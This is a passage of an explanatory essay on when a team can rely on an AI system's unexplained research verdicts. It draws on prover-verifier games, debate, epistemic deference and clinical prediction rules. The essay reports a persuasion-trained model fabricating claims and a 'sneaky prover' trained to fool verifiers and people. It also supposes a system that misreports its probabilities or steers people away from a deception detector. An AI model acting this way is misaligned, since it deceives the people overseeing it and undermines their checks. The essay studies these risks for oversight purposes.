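Reward models can add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested for biases towards features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of comparisons. Rewarding persuasion directly is worse. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model was rewarded only for shifting a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, it went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six.

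Preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on persuasive text made a model better at changing people's attitudes, but further training on preferences added nothing. Still, if a system learns mainly to win approval, the team should expect it to write a more convincing case for project B whether or not B is the better project.

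### Training for arguments that a weaker checker can follow

A prover-verifier game rewards a model for being right as well as convincing. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school maths problems with known answers and repeated these steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
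2. A larger model, the "helpful" prover, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

The sneaky prover is there to expose the verifier's weaknesses, so that the helpful prover can't succeed with arguments that only look good. As the game went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

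Training a model to write legible solutions makes it less accurate than training it for correctness alone. The helpful prover loses reward if the small verifier rejects a correct solution, while a model rewarded only for right answers can use whatever steps lead to them. The loss of accuracy could be large for research judgment, since models trained to reason about research ideas did much worse than models tuned on bare answers. Developers could avoid this loss by leaving the original system unchanged and training a second one to write the arguments, but those arguments might have nothing to do with how the original system reached its verdicts.

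Someone could play this game with pairs of research ideas that experiments have already compared. The helpful prover would argue for the winning idea and the sneaky prover for the losing one. This would work only if a small verifier could tell which argument was better. It may not be able to, since panels of human researchers picked the winner of such pairs only about half the time.

Capable checkers can miss errors even when they have the correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security, and the reference answer. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, partly because it overused the label "partially correct". It unanimously accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a string would cause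 a memory overflow, although all the functions involved stop reading at the first null character.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour. If a model refused every request containing the word "bomb", an explanation that stated this rule would score well, even if the rule was a bad one. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new sources of prompts. Training models to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to the team, gave mixed results.

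### Debate

In a debate, a second AI system does most of the checking. One system, the proposer, supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The other, the critic, disputes one of them. The proposer breaks that claim down further, the critic disputes one of the parts, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. The person can then settle a very long argument by checking one claim, provided that the critic can find a false one.

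Sometimes an argument has a flaw that neither the proposer nor the critic can locate. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose the proposer claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of those claims is false. The critic can know that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without finding a divisor. But to find the false claim, the critic would have to narrow down the divisor, which may take far more computing power than it has. If it guesses, it will pick a true claim nine times out of ten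 and lose. The judge can't reject every argument in which the critic fails to find a flaw, because that would rule out sound arguments too.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic acts as an estimator and gives each of the prover's claims a probability, so it no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no divisor. That is a sensible estimate for someone who knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one, and it doesn't support the conclusion that the number is prime. The prover can't reliably show that a particular estimate is wrong unless it has located the divisor.

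Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game without much more computing power than its opponent, but the proof needs some assumptions. The estimator must have roughly as much computing power as the prover, or the prover could exploit patterns that the estimator can't detect. Honest arguments must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 steps that all have to hold might fail this condition. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being correct and treats the steps as independent, it gives the whole argument only about a 37% chance. The prover would have to find a more stable argument, which might not exist. Finally, a person must be able to judge the smallest claims correctly.

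That last assumption probably fails for the verdict on project B. Suppose the proposer makes three claims: that project A's detector will stop working when developers retrain the model, that the team has enough computing power to measure goal shifts, and that developers will change their training if project B finds a large shift.

The debate works well if the critic attacks the claim about the detector. The proposer might argue that the detector relies on a particular pattern of internal activity, that retraining alters this pattern, and that refitting the detector each time would cost too much. The team can test the effect of retraining on a small model and estimate the cost of refitting. It can check the claim about computing power in much the same way.

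The claim about developers is harder to check. The proposer might argue that developers already train on text from other models, that a shift found in small models will also appear in large ones, and that developers act on results like this. The team can look up what developers train on. When the critic challenges the step from small models to large ones, the proposer lists five earlier findings that also held in large models, and the critic lists four that did not. That step then depends on whether goal shift is more like the five or the four. The proposer thinks it is more like the five, but may be unable to give a further reason. It may have learned to recognize the resemblance from thousands of past projects without learning any smaller claims that would support it.

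So the human judge has to rely on a hunch, and the team turned to the system because it wasn't sure of its own hunches. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem. If the estimator gives a probability of 60% and the prover argues that this is too low, nobody can tell which is right without running the experiment on a large model. Even so, the team has learned that the verdict may depend on whether the effect carries over to larger models, which it might be able to test on a medium-sized model before committing a year of work.

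### Which remedy suits which kind of illegibility?

When the system gives no reasons, the team can ask for them or train it to give them, but this works only if the system can state what its judgment is based on. If it can't, the team will probably get false reasons, which may be worse than having none.

Editing the proposals remains the best way to expose false reasons, and training that rewards explanations for predicting the system's behaviour might make false reasons rarer. Prover-verifier games and debate test whether an argument is sound, but a sound argument for B may have nothing to do with why the system chose B. If the team can check the argument from start to finish, though, it can fund B because of the argument, and the system's real reasons matter much less.

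Prover-verifier games and debate are most useful when an AI has real reasons for its judgment but they are too long or difficult for people to follow. The evidence for this is thin, since the prover-verifier result comes from grade-school maths and the prover-estimator result is a theorem rather than an experiment. Neither method helps when a judgment is based only on resemblance to past cases, because it has no fuller argument behind it to simplify or break up.

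## Can it be reasonable to accept a conclusion without grasping its reasons?

If project B is recommended only because it resembles past projects, the team may never get an argument it can check. To accept the conclusion, it would have to trust whoever or whatever reached it. People routinely trust human experts in this way, and many philosophers think it is often reasonable. Their arguments only partly apply to AI.

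### How scientists depend on one another

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the collaboration then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If accepting a result required having all the evidence for it, none of them could have accepted their own paper's result.

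Hardwig argues that a person has good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. This holds even when the person could not do the research, assess it or understand it. He also argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson's inquiry will usually produce cruder beliefs than the expert's. In his view, laypeople can raise objections, but they have to let the expert decide whether they are any good.

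Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics collaboration, somebody understood each part of the work, but if the verdict on project B is illegible, there may be nobody who understands why B is better. Hardwig also counts people as experts because they have carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and a model that learned from the names of past winners has not obviously done that. The team needs some other reason to trust the system's verdict, and the obvious candidate is that the system has often been right.

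Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert if they suspect the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less among peers, who can test each other's arguments directly. A team that can't follow an AI system's reasons is in the layperson's position, so it has to worry about the system's aims as well as its competence.

### What can a novice go on?

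Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes this kind of dependence sound blind. A novice who cannot judge the subject may still be able to judge the experts, using five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

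Experts' arguments can help a novice who can't follow them. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against putting much weight on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. The warning applies even more to language models, which can reply quickly and smoothly to almost anything. If a system returns only an answer, such as "B", the novice can't judge how well it argues.

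**Agreement** is worth something only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose judges X and Y both say that B is better. The strength of this evidence is the probability that they would both say so if B were better, divided by the probability that they would both say so if A were better. Goldman splits this ratio into two parts:

P(X says B | B better) / P(X says B | A better) × P(Y says B | X says B, B better) / P(Y says B | X says B, A better)

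If Y always repeats what X says, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y repeats X's answer 80% of the time whether that answer is right or wrong, because the second fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1.

Suppose a model picks the better of two projects, A and B, 70% of the time, and the team starts out undecided between them. One verdict for B makes B 70% likely to be better. Agreement from a second, fully independent judge of the same quality would raise this to about 84%, and a third would raise it to 93%. Agreement among three copies of one model would leave it close to 70%, because the copies share whatever mistakes the model learned. Repeated runs may help a little if the model's answers vary more when it is wrong. Models from different companies are more independent than copies, but they learn from much of the same text. Goldman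 makes a similar point about people in the same field, who often take their views from a common source.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's principle that non-independent agreement adds nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. People who follow a guru, for instance, may at least have chosen which guru to follow, and their choice might be evidence about the guru. But a copy of a model has made no such choice, so Goldman's principle seems fairly likely to hold for agreement among copies.

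**Appraisals** of an AI system include benchmark scores and reports by outside evaluators. General scores may not predict how well a system judges research, as the test on safety proposals showed. Goldman points out that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. If researchers certify a system because it agrees with them, their certification is weak evidence about whether to follow it when it disagrees.

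Interests can distort conclusions a great deal. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system isn't paid, but its training may have taught it to favour what users or its developer like. In the case of Project A, a system that was deceiving people would also have a reason to advise against building a deception detector.

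According to Goldman, **track records** are perhaps the novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can tell that this person knows something, without learning how they know it. Goldman's examples are mostly questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient, so a lucky guess is unlikely. A choice between A and B is easy to guess correctly, so the team would need to see many such verdicts and their outcomes.

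### Should the verdict replace the team's own reasons?

Even if the system has passed these tests, the team still has its own reasons for preferring A, and philosophers disagree about whether those reasons should still count. Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues for the preemption view, on which an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them.

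The main argument for accepting such a conclusion is accuracy. Suppose an AI system picks the better of two projects 70% of the time, a research team does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 46% of pairs, and the system will be right in 61% of those disagreements. If the team always overrides the system when they disagree, the accuracy of its final choices falls from 70% to 60%. If it overrides only some of the time, without knowing when the system is wrong, its accuracy will be somewhere in between.

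However, preemption discards useful information, as the same numbers show. When the team and the system agree, they have a 78% chance of being right, and when they disagree, the system has a 61% chance. A team that discards its own view would use 70% in both cases. It would still choose B, but it might commit a whole year's budget where a two-month pilot would be wiser. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) likewise argues that preemption gives bad results when a person and an authority already share a belief.

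The team may also know more about some subjects than others. If it is right 80% of the time about detectors, then when it disagrees with the authority about them, it has a 63% chance of being right and should override the authority's verdict. Such cases favour the total evidence view, which treats that verdict as one reason to weigh with the rest. Lackey (2016) argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

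Preemption doesn't require people to believe everything an authority says. Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, gives Zagzebski's example of a doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority. Jäger also describes a proposal by Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, that laypeople can always check whether other authorities disagree, whether the argument contains a logical mistake, and whether it implies something false in another field. An illegible verdict makes the last two checks difficult, because there may be no argument to examine.

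Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI makes the usual objections to preemption stronger. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. They also get fewer signs of trouble, since Lange thinks AI systems rarely hesitate or show self-doubt. And a person who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained output has no reasons left to work with. Lange therefore proposes a version of the total evidence view in which the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

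- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system. A record on benchmark results might not cover a study of how goals shift.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors, for example if the verdict changes when the team swaps the order of the proposals.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

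The last condition is hard to apply to an illegible verdict, because the team can't see what the system considered. Lange suggests giving the system the extra reason and asking again, which at least shows whether that reason changes the answer. The proposal is also closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user defers if none of the four conditions holds, and the account doesn't say how much the user's own reasons should count. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

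### Letting the expert choose

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact account of deference. The obvious rule, adopting an expert's probabilities as soon as one learns them, fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of being the best judge in the room. Anyone who assumes that this expert is the best judge must be 100% sure of it under that assumption, so they can't also adopt the expert's 70%.

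Dorst and colleagues replace copying with a weaker principle, Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

If a person deciding whether to defer to an expert learns only that the expert's estimate is at least t, their own estimate should be at least t too. This requirement has been proved equivalent to the person expecting, whatever the options and stakes, to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities settle the choice as by choosing alone.

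Here is an example that applies the principle to the single question of which project is better. The team considers 100 pairs of projects. In each pair it favours A and gives B a 40% chance of being better. It expects the system to behave as follows:

| System's stated chance that B is better | Number of pairs | Pairs in which B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 19 |
| 60% | 20 | 11 |
| 20% | 60 | 10 |

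The principle holds here. B is better in 95% of the pairs where the system gives it at least a 90% chance of being better, and in 30 of the 40 pairs (75%) where the system gives it at least a 60% chance. The principle also holds for low probabilities, since B is better in only 17% of the pairs where the system gives it a 20% chance. The team picks the better project 60 times if it always funds A and 80 times if it follows the system's probabilities.

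Suppose five of B's wins move from the top row to the middle row, so that B is better in 14 pairs in the top row and 16 in the middle one. The system still picks the better project 80 times out of 100, but the principle fails, because B is now better in only 70% of the pairs where the system gives it a 90% chance. If B is so expensive that it is worth funding only when its chance of being better is above 80%, the system's figures would lead the team to fund B in 20 pairs where it shouldn't, while the team on its own would never have funded it. So a high rate of correct choices isn't enough to justify deferring on every decision. The stated probabilities also have to be accurate at the levels that determine what the team decides.

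The original table also shows why the team shouldn't ignore what it knows. When the system states exactly 60%, B is better in only 55% of pairs, so the team should use 55%. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar example about a rain forecaster and points out that using an expert's probability can be better than using one's own, and that combining the two can be better still. That supports the total evidence view, provided that the team knows how to correct the system's figures.

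### What if the system wants something else?

The result of Dorst and colleagues is limited to cases where the expert supplies only probabilities and the person deferring supplies the values that determine which outcome is best. This is like giving power of attorney to someone who will use their own knowledge to pursue the client's goals. Jäger includes a similar condition in one definition of authority, which requires the authority to be prepared to help the other person achieve their goals.

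A system that answers only "B" when asked to choose between A and B doesn't separate its predictions from its priorities. It may have chosen B because it estimates a 70% chance that B will produce a useful result, or because B is more likely to lead to a publication, even though it rates A as more useful. The team could ask for probabilities of specific outcomes, such as whether a goal shift found in small models will also appear in large ones, and then apply the team's own priorities. This helps if the system's priorities merely differ from the team's, but not if the system is willing to misreport its probabilities.

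### Reliance and trust

Perhaps the team can treat the system as an instrument, like a thermometer, rather than as an expert whose motives matter. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a similar view, computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. They argue that scientists may rely on a computer simulation they can't follow, as long as they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from checking the software, comparing its output with the world, testing whether results hold when the set-up changes, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

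This fits the intuition that the team could reasonably act on an unexplained verdict if enough earlier ones had turned out well. But some systems are reliable only under certain conditions, and people may not know what those are. Koskinen describes a small printed sticker that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Ordinary test photographs would never have revealed this weakness. If nobody knows what a system responds to, it is hard to tell which new research proposals might cause a similar error.

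Koskinen's own objection is that scientists need more than reliability from one another. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance by saying that only trust can be betrayed. A physicist trusts colleagues not to fake data and to make acceptable choices about which risks of error to run, and those colleagues can answer for their choices. When scientists use instruments, they usually trust the people who designed them and understand how they work. Koskinen argues that this isn't possible with AI systems so complex that even their developers can't fully grasp them, because no one can take full, informed responsibility for what the system does. Scientists can rely on such a system, but they can't trust it as they would a colleague.

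A defender of reliabilism could reply that human colleagues are opaque too. Koskinen accepts that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves, so the objection depends more on responsibility than on transparency. The objection also doesn't show that the system's verdicts are wrong. But responsibility gives the team some reason to believe a colleague's advice before testing it, because a colleague who recommends B to help a friend risks their reputation. The team has no such assurance from an AI system, so its reasons for relying on one have to come more from tests, and from people who will answer for how they ran them.

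### What is lost without understanding

Hardwig suggests that a person might know, on a physicist's word, that a quark is a fundamental particle without understanding what that means. Such knowledge can be true and well supported, and it may be enough for a single choice. If the team must fund A or B on Friday and will never face a similar question, understanding the verdict might not change which one it funds.

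Research usually involves a long series of choices, though. Suppose the team funds B, then loses half its computing budget midway through the project. If it knew that B was promising because goal shifts in small models tend to appear in large ones, it would keep the comparison between model sizes and cut something else. If it knows only that B was the better project, it has to ask the system again. It also can't tell whether a new result has undermined the original case for B, or apply what made B promising to a third project.

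The loss can also make later mistakes harder to catch. Lange warns that specialists who routinely defer may lose the skill to notice when an AI system is wrong. In the physics collaboration, members who couldn't check one number could still check others, and together they covered the whole experiment. A team that took every research direction from a system whose reasoning it couldn't understand would gradually lose the people who could tell it when to stop doing so.

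## What did clinical prediction rules show about overriding a better predictor?

The team deciding whether to override the verdict on project B is in roughly the position clinicians have been in since the 1950s, when psychologists began comparing clinical judgment with simple formulas. In some of these comparisons, researchers also recorded what happened when clinicians saw the formula's answer and could overrule it.

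A clinical prediction rule is a fixed recipe for turning a few facts about a patient into a diagnosis, a probability or a recommended action. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a well-known one in 1965. It uses five scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to sort psychiatric patients into "psychotic" and "neurotic" (then the usual label for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety):

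(Lie + Paranoia + Schizophrenia) − (Hysteria + Psychasthenia)

The names are those of the questionnaire's scales. A total of 45 or more means psychotic, and anything lower means neurotic. A patient who scores 50, 60 and 65 on the first three scales and 70 and 72 on the other two gets 175 − 142 = 33, so the rule's answer is neurotic. (An average member of the public scores about 50 on every scale, which gives a total of 50 and a diagnosis of psychosis. The rule works only for the kind of patient Goldberg built it for.)

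Goldberg tested the rule on 861 patients, and it was right about 70% of the time. Twenty-nine judges, some experienced clinicians and some trainees, studied the same questionnaire results and averaged 62%. The best judge reached 67%.

### The score after 136 studies

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, set off the dispute in 1954 with the book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions from information about a person. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl counted about 20 studies that existed when the book came out. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one.

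By 1989, formulas had matched or beaten experts in virtually all of nearly 100 studies. Many clinicians objected that a formula describes groups, whereas they had to decide about one person. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still much rather have one bullet in the revolver than five. The odds matter in the same way to a team that will fund only one project.

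Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in 2000. It covered 136 comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to school grades and criminal reoffending. Grove and Meehl had already sorted the same studies by who won:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinician clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

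Other ways of counting in the meta-analysis lowered the formula's share to as little as 33% and raised the clinicians' to as much as 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl observed that the later studies overwhelmingly had results like those of the first few.

In about half of the studies, clinicians and formulas were about equally accurate, so an institution would have lost little accuracy by leaving the decision to its staff, though a formula would usually have been cheaper. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight studies in which clinicians did better to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula.

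### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction, because the injury is decisive and too rare for anyone to have built into the formula. Similarly, if the only engineer who could build project B resigned this morning, the team has good reason to override a verdict based on the written proposals.

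In practice, clinicians make too many exceptions to statistical rules. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same test results, inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. When clinicians also saw the rule's answer and were free to ignore it, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%. The rule helped both groups, but both would have done better by following it every time.

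It is hard to override a rule well. When there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are corrections. Suppose a rule is right in 70 of 100 cases and a clinician overrides it in 20. The clinician improves on the rule only if it was wrong in more than 10 of those 20, although it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall. If the rule is right in 90 of 100 cases, a clinician who overrides it 20 times can at best match its accuracy, by correcting all 10 of its mistakes and creating 10 new ones.

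A broken leg is easily enough reason to override a rule's prediction that a professor will go to the cinema. An impression that the professor looked tired might only lower the chance from 90% to 80%, so "yes" would still be the better bet. Most of what tempts people to override a rule is probably weak evidence like this.

Dawes and colleagues thought that clinicians might beat the rule if they overrode it less often, but nobody had tested this properly at the time. Clinicians' success probably also depends on whether they find out how their exceptions turn out.

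### The rule was the easy one to follow

Goldberg's rule was easier to follow than the clinicians it outperformed, so this history is not evidence in favor of black boxes. Anyone can work through the rule with a pencil, while the clinicians could not fully say how they weighed one scale against another. A hospital that adopted the rule because it was transparent would have made the right choice, but the rule's accuracy on 861 patients, not its transparency, justified that choice.

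The team's position is the reverse, because its reasons for preferring A are written down and the system's reasons for B are hidden. But if the system has been more accurate than the team on similar projects, overriding it has the same expected effect on accuracy.

A clinician could see that Goldberg's five scores contained nothing about broken legs. When the predictor is opaque, the team may override its verdict because of a fact it has already taken into account, and so count that fact twice. If the team gives the system the news of the resignation, as Lange would suggest, and it still ranks B ahead by the same margin, either it has information about a replacement engineer or it is missing something important, and the team can probably find out which.

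### Why doctors often beat their decision aids

Formulas look much less impressive in emergency medicine. *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment* (Schriger, Elder and Cooper, 2017) reviewed 18 years of research articles in one journal and found 171 that evaluated an aid to doctors' decisions. Forty of these used old records, so the researchers could not have asked the doctors what they thought. Of the other 131, only 15 compared the aid with doctors' unaided judgment. Including six comparisons published elsewhere, the aid was superior in only two of the 21.

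Doctors did better than the decision aid in 29% of comparisons, according to *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023). One of the two aids that beat doctors was a neural network for patients with chest pain (*Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation*, ACEP Now), so transparency did not distinguish the good aids from the bad ones. The editorial *When Do Clinical Decision Rules Improve Patient Care?* reports that two common rules for estimating a patient's risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, did worse than skilled clinicians' overall impression.

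These results probably differ from those of the 136 studies because of the information available to each side. Goldberg's judges had only the information that the rule used. A doctor in an emergency department has also talked to the patient and examined them, while the aid uses only a few facts, and some of the aids that Schriger and colleagues counted were single laboratory tests or scans. It seems likely that formulas are better than people at weighing a given set of facts, but that people can still predict better when they have more facts.

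*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) also reports that rules are rarely superior to clinical judgment, but it attributes the differences mostly to rules and clinicians using different thresholds for sending patients for tests. A cautious rule misses fewer sick patients but sends more healthy ones for tests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

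Schriger and colleagues' other finding, that hardly anyone makes the comparison, may matter more to the team. If the team reads that a system picks the better research idea 77% of the time, they still don't know whether it would beat their own judgment on the projects they must choose between.

### A sepsis alarm that worked better for its developer

A predictor can do well when its developer tests it and badly elsewhere. Researchers check for this with external validation, which means testing the predictor on cases from somewhere other than where its developer built it.

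In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluates the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't only 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

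Epic had reported much better figures. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected that Epic's analysis defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise, but did not call the analysis wrong. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possible cause, the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly because its inputs reflected the doctors' suspicions.

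The original model's problem was not complexity. The model was a form of regression, which adds up weighted facts much as Goldberg's rule does, although Epic did not disclose the details. Its 2022 replacement combines many decision trees and is harder to follow, yet Wong and colleagues found it more accurate at all four health systems they studied. On the same measure as before, the new model scored between 82% and 92%, and the old one between 65% and 84%.

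Even the new model needed local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. With thresholds set this way, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

A research system's track record could mislead in similar ways. Benchmark wins, like billing codes, may not measure what the team cares about. And if the system can read respected researchers' opinions of a proposal, it may do well by repeating them, which wouldn't help much with a proposal nobody has discussed.

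### Does a trial remove the need for an explanation?

Some ethicists argue that medicine shouldn't require explanations for AI systems' outputs, because it has never required them for treatments. As with metformin, doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on explanations that were plausible and easy to understand but false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials eventually showed that it didn't. On this view, hospitals should judge an opaque system by testing it and use it only for the tasks on which it has passed, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

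Critics reply that an accurate prediction helps patients only if doctors act on it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand or misread its output. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore do patients more good. Some critics also doubt that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and understanding, since simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on orderly medical data.

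In a much-discussed case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as safer than average. They were, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so using the rating to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. Defenders of opaque systems answer that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be using its predictions for a different decision. That seems right, but somebody has to notice that the decision is different, and a readable model makes this easier. A system trained on past AI projects might likewise favour a topic because well-staffed laboratories had worked on it, and a small team could easily miss this.

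A randomised trial answers much of the critics' first objection, because it tests the system together with the people who use it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether each scan needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

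The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. But the trial achieved its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse.

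The trial gave hospitals grounds to trust the AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan, without anyone explaining its individual decisions. It doesn't show that the AI could work without radiologists, who still read every scan. The trial also needed about 100,000 women facing the same decision, and up to two years for missed cancers to appear.

### What a person with a veto adds

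People often think of a human with a veto as the safe option. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing what the AI had to offer. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. (This second comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the winner of any one experiment may owe some of its lead to luck.)

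The result depends heavily on who is better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over the people. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
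|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. With the hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, and letting them overrule the AI lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Across the 106 experiments, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

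Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected and analysed 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but that could simply be because they led people to follow the AI more often, as in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

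In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and few researchers have tested it directly. Just three of the 106 experiments in the earlier review fixed such a division in advance.

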